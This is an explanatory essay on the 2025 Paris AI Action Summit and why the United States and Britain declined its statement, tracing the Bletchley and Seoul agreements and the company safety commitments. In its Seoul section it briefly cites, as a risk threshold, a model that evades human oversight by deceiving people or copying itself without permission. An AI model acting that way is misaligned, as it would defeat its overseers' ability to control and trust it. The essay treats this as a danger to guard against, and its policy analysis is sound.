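# Could a safety-focused Paris summit have kept the United States in AI risk cooperation?

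## What had the United States agreed to before Paris, and what is the dispute about?

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host one in June 2027. The United States signed the main government texts at Bletchley Park and in Seoul under President Joe Biden, but refused to sign the one in Paris, three weeks after Donald Trump took office. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether France's choice of agenda contributed to the refusal.

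The disagreement concerns policy on frontier AI and catastrophic AI risk. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the term's spread to 2023, when researchers proposed that governments regulate only the handful of models powerful enough to threaten public safety and leave most AI companies alone. Critics answered that such rules would centralise power and target speculative dangers. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, either because people misuse it, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, or because humans lose control of it. AI risk cooperation is joint work between governments on that risk. It ranges from signing a text that names the danger to accepting limits on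 AI development.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023, shortly after the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had urged him to take the lead on one. Hawks in his Conservative Party opposed inviting China. Ritchie and colleagues write that his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the result.

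The United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, along with China, 26 other countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, attributes the substantial risks of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that act against what people want from them. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and said the danger is hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

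The governments promised much less than that language might suggest. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective" national policies, while accepting that their approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to test their models and to be open about their plans. They set no limit on any model and created no body to check on anyone. Although the summit had "safety" in its name, its declaration goes beyond safety. It opens with the opportunities of AI and also covers human rights, bias, privacy and the UN's development goals.

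On the second day, a smaller group that included the United States but not China went somewhat further. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss working together on testing models, according to *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement released by the UK government. The summit also launched an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

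### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later the governments produced three more texts, all reproduced by the Australian government in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. The United States agreed to all three texts. China took part in the talks but did not sign any of the texts.

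The leaders now placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as related goals. They also called for policies that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable AI. The Biden administration accepted this wording, but the Trump administration reportedly objected to similar themes in Paris.

The ministers' promise on risk thresholds matters most for the later dispute. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk that counts as severe if nobody puts safeguards in place. As examples of what might cross a threshold, the ministers described a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify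 the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK government said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' own passage on thresholds is weaker. It does not call for shared ones or specify what a government would do once a model crossed a threshold. Still, it gave the next host a specific task to finish and a date for it.

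Companies made a parallel promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen firms signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States and Zhipu AI from China. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. Each company must also define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and set out in advance what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each firm was to publish a framework covering these points by the French summit.

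The companies set these limits themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and the text calls the commitments voluntary. In a press release from the UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

The Seoul pledge eventually had 20 signatories, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Many had complied when the Paris summit opened, though none presented its framework there, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. The pledge does not account for all of this work, because Anthropic,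 OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul.

### The American part under Biden

The United States contributed more through its own actions than through the statements it signed. In the week of the Bletchley summit, Biden issued an executive order on AI, and his administration announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). Its tasks were to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop testing standards and work with similar institutes abroad, beginning with the British one. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were both at the summit when the institute was announced.

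The only compulsory part of the American programme was in the executive order, which required US developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. A later president could revoke this requirement, and the United States had no obligation to other countries to keep it.

The United States cooperated most closely with Britain. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, which the UK government summarised in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The summary lists what the two institutes "intend" to do: develop a common approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges and share information across their work.

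In August 2024 the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, 2024). These agreements were not legally binding either (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

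The United States also led the effort to link the institutes. Raimondo launched an international network at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The American institute chaired it, and the initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

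The network's first results were modest and technical. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (NIST, 2024), a fact sheet, describes a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. American, British and Singaporean experts led the exercise, which covered academic knowledge, a type of factual error and performance in several languages. The members wanted to learn how to test models across borders, and one lesson was that small differences in method can change the results. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material and impersonation. The members also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including that others can reproduce it.

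Little of this touched biological weapons or loss of control directly. At the same meeting, the US government announced a separate taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. Its members all came from American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, so the most sensitive work stayed within the US government. The partners mainly shared methods, but they planned to do more. The fact sheet describes the pilot test as preparation for broader joint exercises before the Paris summit, and the network meant to draw up a roadmap for the summit.

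### How much there was to lose

Everything the United States had promised other governments was voluntary. The Bletchley and Seoul texts are political declarations, and the memorandum with Britain is a list of intentions. None of them provides for inspections or penalties. A new administration could end AI risk cooperation by declining to sign the next statement and letting the joint work lapse, without having to withdraw from a treaty.

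That limits the damage an American exit could do, but does not eliminate it. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that the series was valuable because it was regular and because no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems. Regular summits gave companies and governments deadlines, as when the Seoul summit made Paris the deadline for company frameworks. Some of the memo's writers wanted the series to continue, so they had reason to rate it highly. The company frameworks support their argument to some extent, but the governments' risk thresholds, which were due for discussion by the same date, fit it less well. On this account, Washington could take away momentum, technical help and its prestige in 2025, but not a legal guarantee, because its partners had never had one.

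### Paris, and two explanations of the American refusal

The Paris summit brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote investment and opportunity rather than to manage risk. It closed with a non-binding "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement). The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Of the first three summits, only Bletchley Park produced a declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. The Paris signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments, but they set no risk thresholds. Reuters reported that the United States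 did not immediately explain its decision. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

The cover argument is that France's opportunity agenda made it easier for the United States to leave. A government loses little by rejecting a broad statement on inclusion and sustainability, but it would find it harder to defend refusing to work on biological attacks or loss of control. A safety agenda might therefore have kept the United States in.

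According to the symptom argument, American policy had changed so much by February 2025 that no safety-centred summit could have succeeded. The new administration would have turned down a serious safety text too. On this view, the missing American signature was a symptom of that policy change and was not caused by the summit's framing.

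## What did France change, and when did it decide to?

The cover argument assumes that France could have chosen a different agenda. France had renamed the summit more than five months before the US election of 5 November 2024, and its working groups were meeting by that summer. These dates do not fit the explanation that French officials shifted the focus to opportunity to please Trump after he won, which would have made the agenda itself a product of the American policy shift.

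### The name and the workstreams

In a declaration on 21 May 2024, which the Australian government reproduced, the leaders in Seoul looked forward to the "upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The Biden administration agreed to that text, including the summit's new name.

Macron had put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business executive, in charge of the preparations. That July, she explained the name on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She thought the word "safety" drew attention to risks and so kept people from being "on the front foot". After two summits, France also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She was in Washington to see American officials, and said nobody yet knew how the US election would turn out.

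The organisers divided the work into five streams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The five contact groups met regularly from summer 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The public interest AI group, which had more than 200 people, had been working since June, according to the French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

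Those are official accounts from 2025, but the July interview supports them. In it, Bouverot already described public interest AI as the most important track, with others on work and on the testing of models. *AI and Democracy* (2024), a notice from the consultation platform Make.org, records that on 18 September several French institutions and a think tank, in partnership with the presidency, opened a public consultation on the summit's key themes. The agenda was already broad by the first meetings, though the exact titles of the five streams may have been settled later.

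Nothing French officials said in mid-2024 suggests that they planned around a Trump victory, though they could have guessed that he might win. Their stated complaints were about Biden's policy.

### Why France wanted a different summit

France objected to the safety agenda partly out of opposition to American power. Bouverot had co-chaired a government AI commission that reported to Macron in March 2024. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget (2024) says the commission's report largely dismissed the dangers of frontier AI as hype. The commission suggested that talk of such dangers served to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to the companies that already dominated it, most of them American.

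The French commission was particularly hostile to a Biden measure that required US providers of computing power to tell their government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. Washington justified the measure by the risks of the models, but the commission saw it as an attempt to slow foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination.

So the French agenda was partly a reaction to the Biden administration. Pouget wrote in July 2024 that France had already deprioritised misuse and loss of control, and that its alternative agenda seemed at least partly intended to oppose the American and British treatment of AI as a security matter. Macron had promoted openness in AI since 2018. France also had firms to look after, above all Mistral, a Paris start-up whose strategy relied on openly available models. France had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail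 by trying to weaken the rules for powerful systems. Pouget thought France would need to persuade other countries that it was not simply protecting its own companies. He also warned that reversing governments' earlier agreements on risk could antagonise allies.

France's second reason was that it wanted more countries to take part. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that the summits should not be a conversation "for the happy few". She said that people she met from Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia asked how they could take part in AI at all, and that she wanted to offer them computing power, data and practical training. A government with no advanced AI industry has little to contribute to a discussion of how to test the most capable models, so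 this aim shifted the agenda away from frontier AI, regardless of anyone's view of the risks.

France also wanted to address effects that people could already see, including changes to jobs, disinformation, the use of copyrighted work, a market dominated by a few companies, and AI's electricity use, which was expected, according to the press kit, to be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023. Bouverot asked what frontier models or "red teaming", the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, meant to ordinary citizens. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and limiting climate change.

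Bouverot's case on safety was more specific than her critics usually acknowledge. She opposed further voluntary commitments because she thought governments had collected enough of them and should first take stock of what companies had promised. When her interviewer objected that nobody checks voluntary commitments, she agreed that this was a weakness. She proposed technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them. A summit that delivered this could have done more for safety than another declaration.

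Several people who attended or followed the summit welcomed the change. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2025) said, "Past summits focused on laying the groundwork for AI safety," and called the focus on action "exactly what we need right now". The Commission had an investment plan to announce. In Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, a member of the summit's steering committee credited France with "widening the aperture" and with taking advice from a broad range of people through working groups and open calls. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, and France gave such groups a larger role than they had at Bletchley Park.

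A commentary in Tech Policy Press went much further and said "good riddance" to AI safety. It traced the safety agenda to two public appeals in 2023, an open letter calling for a pause in training giant models and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. It argued that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they used the phrase "AI safety" because it could mean almost anything. There is some truth in this description of the earlier summits, whose declarations mixed catastrophe with bias and privacy. But it is a weaker reason to drop the subject, because the Seoul ministers had described specific dangers, such as a model that helps a non-state group make a chemical weapon, and a government can work on those without believing in human extinction.

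### What took place in Paris

Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries. France invited ten times as many people, which CSIS observed made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment. On 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron announced that private companies would invest €109 billion in French AI over the following years. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, reported that he compared the plan to Stargate, the American AI infrastructure programme of at least $500 billion that Trump had unveiled in January. Von der Leyen followed with a European total of €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

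Trump, the new American president, did have an influence here. In his speech at the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall where the summit met, Macron played on Trump's slogan about oil drilling and said that France, with its nuclear power stations, could just "plug, baby, plug". The joke and the Stargate comparison both date from 2025. They suggest that Macron was competing with Trump for investors, which gave him a reason to stress opportunity even more than the 2024 plans required.

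Company leaders took up the theme. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out, Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, also argued for moving faster.

The French plans still included safety. The press kit promised that the trust stream would produce work on how AI affects cyber security and on how to detect and contain serious misuse, and that the summit would take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments. A French Foreign Ministry memo gave anticipating "the most extreme risks" as one reason for building trust in AI, alongside deepfakes and fraud. CSIS therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. However, the press kit's account of the trust stream does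 not mention loss of control.

The programme offered much less than planned. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls the discussion of risk "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations put together sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks at short notice, in hotels around the city. A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, adds that the official programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks. If so, France dropped the stocktaking that Bouverot had proposed in July and that its own press kit still advertised. That stocktaking would have been the best defence of having no new commitments.

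Present-day harms did not clearly gain attention from this, as RUSI found discussion of them "notably muted" as well. The summit's practical results were in other areas. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade body techUK, lists Current AI, which launched with $400 million for public interest projects, and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact. These addressed two of France's stated aims, and neither had a counterpart at Bletchley Park or Seoul.

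#### "Science fiction"

Critics of the summit often cite Bouverot's remark at the opening ceremony that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", quoted in a Xinhua report in China Daily, *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". According to RUSI, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Existential risk is the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

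The quoted sentence does not mention existential risk, and the press kit uses similar words about demystifying AI for the public. But Bouverot had been more explicit shortly before the summit, when she said that there was no evidence "today" of the risk that an AI system could escape human control, and that the British summit had come at a science-fiction moment in the public debate. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, presented this as a dismissal of catastrophic risks in general. That overstates her position, since the French plans did cover serious malicious use, but the critics had understood her correctly on loss of control.

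#### The International AI Safety Report

The final version of the scientific report that governments had launched at Bletchley Park came out about a week before the Paris summit. Bengio and 95 other experts worked on it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. It assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

In Paris, the International AI Safety Report was the subject of a side event in a back room while corporate executives had the main stage, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. RUSI also places the discussion in a back room, but techUK puts the report's publication first among the summit's outcomes. Both descriptions can be true, because the summit gave the scientists a deadline and then gave their findings little attention. Bengio spoke at many of the side events.

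A more sympathetic account of the summit, on the website of the UN programme AI for Good, described the scientists' work as "somewhat out of kilter" with a French approach that "looked to tools not rules". That is an odd reason to set the work aside, because the scientists' report made no policy recommendations and so proposed no rules.

### The text of the statement

Three dated copies of the Paris statement show what France changed in the last two weeks. The first is a leaked draft, published by Transformer and dated 30 January, ten days after Trump's inauguration. The second is a note to EU member states dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The third is the final text of 11 February, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and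 the Planet* (2025).

| Subject | Draft, 30 January | Council note, 7 February | Final text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park and Seoul | Praise for their role in cooperation on safety; voluntary commitments "noted" | Same | Same |
| Further work on risk | Information integrity and transparency | Same | Same |
| Risk thresholds, loss of control, biological weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent |
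| Inclusion | "Inclusive" approach, help for developing countries, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Same | Same |
| Sustainability | In the title and priorities; an observatory on AI's energy use | Same | Same |
| United Nations | Support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel | Same | Same, plus a footnote on an earlier UN summit process |
| Other governance forums | Signatories "take notes" of their discussions | Work towards a "mapping" of existing governance | Same as 30 January |
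| Military AI | No exclusion in the published copy | Footnote limiting the text to civil uses | Same footnote |

The passage on safety is the same in all three versions. Signatories call the two earlier summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity", meaning disinformation and manipulated content. Elsewhere they ask for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and list safety among the topics for global reflection. No version mentions the International AI Safety Report, though all three include support for a new scientific panel under the UN.

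The governments also did not finish the work on risk thresholds that their ministers had agreed to in Seoul. Transformer pointed out that the leaked draft contained neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them, and the final text added neither. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that had helped to run the public consultation, was more positive. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", but asked for stronger international work on systemic risks.

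The differences between the copies are small. France filled in the number of countries and named nine founding members of the public interest platform, including Kenya, Chile, India and Germany. The sentence about "mapping" appears only in the Council's copy, so officials in Brussels may have circulated an older version than its date suggests. The added footnote on the UN refers to the World Summit on the Information Society, a process that began in 2003, so the final text's position on the UN became slightly more favourable, if it changed at all.

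These changes don't look like an attempt to meet American objections. The Americans reportedly objected to the language on inclusion, the environment and multilateral bodies, all of which stayed. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, they also objected to references to existential risk. None of the three copies contains such a reference.

Comparing the copies does not show whether American diplomats won changes before 30 January, or asked for some afterwards and were refused. The copies do show that France kept the contested themes until the end, despite public warning that the United States might not sign. The week before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI safety institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interest, and that if Washington declined, Britain should strongly consider doing the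 same.

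## Why did the United States refuse to sign?

The US government published no explanation for refusing to sign when the Paris summit closed. The evidence of its motive comes from press reports of the negotiations, most of which rely on unnamed sources, and from Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day.

Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and that the administration had said so many times (Daily Tribune, 2026). He was describing American policy in general, not the Paris statement. His words are consistent with one of the objections that journalists reported in 2025, but they do not confirm that this objection was the decisive reason the United States refused to sign.

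### Objections to the wording

The best-placed witness was an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks on the text. The official told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism, meaning work through shared international bodies, had put the Americans off (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, 2025). The official was anonymous and worked for a government that had taken the other side.

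The statement contains plenty of such language. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada acknowledges work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. One of its six priorities is closer coordination in international governance.

The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* (2025) that the Americans had pushed France to remove the language about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about "taking into account international frameworks". The newspaper did not name a source. If the report was right, American diplomats tried to change the text and France refused, which the surviving drafts alone cannot show.

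The Times did not report when the Americans made the request. By the eve of the summit, France could not easily have agreed to it. All 27 EU member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), so a substantive change after that would probably have meant consulting them again.

Other, less direct accounts agree. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites Politico for the American objection to "sustainable" and "inclusive". CSIS says the United States "reportedly" also objected to references to diversity and environmental challenges. These accounts may not be independent, since reporters at the same summit often talk to the same few diplomats.

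The evidence for diversity as a reason for the refusal is the weakest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who attended the summit, wrote in a commentary for RUSI that people "widely speculated" about it. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), that the refusal was unsurprising from an administration that blacklisted such terms, but this was a critic's informed guess.

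The statement uses "diversity" only for the range of AI developers and for languages, and it mentions gender equality once, in a long list. The word "climate" does not appear, although the text covers AI's energy use and its effect on the environment. The Trump administration, which had turned against diversity programmes at home in January, might still have disliked the words themselves. The Biden administration had accepted similar words in Seoul.

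Together, the reports make it likely that Washington objected to the language on inclusion, sustainability and international bodies. They do not show which objection mattered most, or whether the United States would have signed if France had conceded every point. A short statement on frontier AI could have left out all of this language, so this evidence supports the cover argument.

### The reported condition on existential risk

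Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that on the first day of the summit, The Times reported that the United States had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. If that report is correct, France would have given the Americans another reason to refuse by adding more safety language.

The claim is second-hand, and the original article is hard to trace. The Times did not repeat it the next day in its account of the refusal, which lists American objections but does not mention existential risk. The European Policy Centre also reported that the United States objected to references to existential risk, though it may have relied on the same article.

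There are still reasons to take the claim seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh was in Paris and named the newspaper. He also wants the United States to cooperate on AI risk, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its hostility.

The final text is consistent with the report but cannot confirm it. France kept the references to the UN and the environment, and the United States refused to sign, as one would expect if Washington had set such a condition and France had ignored it. The text leaves out existential risk, but so did the leaked draft of 30 January. France had its own reasons for the omission, so it can be explained without an American demand.

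It would also be a little odd for negotiators to demand the removal of something that was not there. The Americans may have seen an earlier version that mentioned it, or wanted to stop another government from adding it late. Or the newspaper may have reported a general dislike of the subject as a formal condition. Nothing published shows which of these happened.

Even if the condition was genuine, it might have been narrower than it sounds. A government can refuse to discuss human extinction and still work on the risks of biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm but never used the word "existential", so it would have complied with a ban on that word.

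Ó hÉigeartaigh left open the possibility of American cooperation. He argued that American support should be easier to win for work confined to the security risks of the most advanced models, because such work threatened Vance's policy less than broad rules for all of society would. But officials who did not want to see the phrase in print may have disliked the whole subject. The report is plausible but unconfirmed, so it cannot settle the dispute in favour of the symptom argument.

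### What Vance said

Vance's speech on 11 February was his first major policy address as vice president, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He spoke for about fifteen minutes and did not mention the statement his government was refusing to sign.

Commentators used Vance's speech to explain the refusal anyway. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explains Washington's decision by listing his complaints. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, also infer the motive from what he said.

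That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because Vance mostly attacked binding laws and the Paris statement contains none. Some of the statement's priorities are also close to his. The signatories wanted innovation to thrive, AI to improve labour markets and the industry not to be dominated by a few companies, while Vance promised growth that favours workers and "a level playing field" for small developers.

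The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that his hostility to regulation and his attitude to work on risk were different in strength.

#### Regulation

Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off" and said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions. He objected that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, exposed small firms to endless legal costs. He added that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

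Neither law is about catastrophic AI risk. Heise online reported that Vance also sharply criticised the EU's AI Act, which does contain rules for the most powerful models, but he did not name it in the speech. He did not reject international rules altogether, and asked for regimes that foster AI technology "rather than strangle it".

#### Safety

Vance was dismissive of AI safety in his speech. He opened by saying that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he treated as the theme of an earlier summit. He thought conferences on new technology tended to be too risk averse, and he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quotes him conceding, towards the end of the speech, that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", but adding that "focus matters". He did not deny that the risks exist,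 but he proposed no joint work on them.

Vance was also suspicious of people who ask for safety rules. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for them, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Macron's own AI commission had made almost the same complaint in 2024. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst Wildeford agrees with several points in Vance's speech but calls this one wrong, because the largest technology companies generally lobby against regulation.

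The Trump administration may have understood "safety" differently from the participants at Bletchley Park. The Financial Times noted that people around Trump, including Elon Musk, had attacked the Biden administration's "woke" safety concerns, such as bias and misinformation. Vance ridiculed image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would never restrict free speech, but he did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

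The Paris statement was unlikely to overcome this objection. The only kind of risk it promised further work on was the risk to "information integrity", which covers the disinformation that Vance openly mocked governments for policing, though the press accounts do not list that promise among the American objections. France had also dropped the dangers that an American security official might have taken seriously.

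#### China and the offer of partnership

Vance did treat some AI capabilities as dangerous when discussing rival states. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would block them. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Without naming China, he warned other countries that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

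This leaves room for security cooperation among allies, but it fits poorly with a summit meant to get Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text, as both had at Bletchley Park. The Times reported that Vance had walked out of Macron's gala dinner in protest at Chinese comments, although he thanked Macron for a "lovely dinner" when he took the stage. China then signed the statement. None of the press accounts gives the Chinese signature as a reason for the American refusal.

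He also said that the United States did not want to "go it alone" and that "America wants to partner with all of you". He invited other governments to follow the US model of light regulation and described his country as the "partner of choice" for those expanding their use of AI. A country could accept that offer by buying American technology and not restricting American companies. This partnership had little to do with the joint testing of models that the Biden administration had promoted.

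Vance's speech broke sharply with American policy, but it was not a surprise. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that it was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in *Emergency blog post* on his way home from Paris that some of the main themes were roughly what he had expected, including the warnings about overregulation and the emphasis on American leadership. Vance was therefore probably not reacting to the French text. The speech is strong evidence of the administration's general priorities but weak evidence of why it turned down this particular statement. It rules out a common European-style regulatory regime much more clearly than it rules out a narrow agreement on security.

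### Why Britain refused as well

Britain, which also refused to sign, did give a reason. The government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. It was asking for more in the statement, whereas the Americans reportedly wanted less. CSIS concluded that the two countries had refused "for very different reasons".

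Many people doubted the British account. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the government's complaint that the statement did too little.

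The timing also encouraged suspicion that Britain was following the United States. Reports that Britain would not sign came after the United States had reportedly raised concerns about the wording, according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*. heise online mentioned reports that Britain saw no point in a joint declaration without the United States, the leading AI nation, and did not want to oppose it. Tasioulas and colleagues also saw Britain as aligning itself with Washington. A Downing Street spokesperson denied this, telling the BBC, "This isn't about the US."

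Several facts support the denial. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it did not share the reported American dislike of the word "sustainable". The Times reported that the day before the refusal, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the country would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would press ahead with mandatory AI testing that would involve American companies. Pleasing Trump was therefore probably not the government's only concern. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern with national security. Wildeford accepted the official explanation and was glad that neither country had signed.

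Britain had signed broad declarations at the two earlier summits, so it may have had a real complaint about security but found it much easier to act on once the United States was refusing. It is unclear how much each motive mattered, but the answer affects what a safety agenda could have achieved. If Britain's main objection was about security, a text that said more about dangerous capabilities would probably have won its signature. If it was mainly following the United States, such a text would have made little difference unless the Americans signed too.

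France could in principle have met both governments' public and reported complaints by adding language on security risks for the British and removing references to inclusion, sustainability and the UN for the Americans. Only the reported ban on existential risk might have prevented this, and only if American officials applied it to catastrophic risks in general.

### Who else was missing

Counts of the signatories differ because the published lists differ. Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy, published a longer list than the Canadian one. It adds the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and several non-governmental bodies, including the AI company Hugging Face. It also names Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it covers 57 countries instead of 58.

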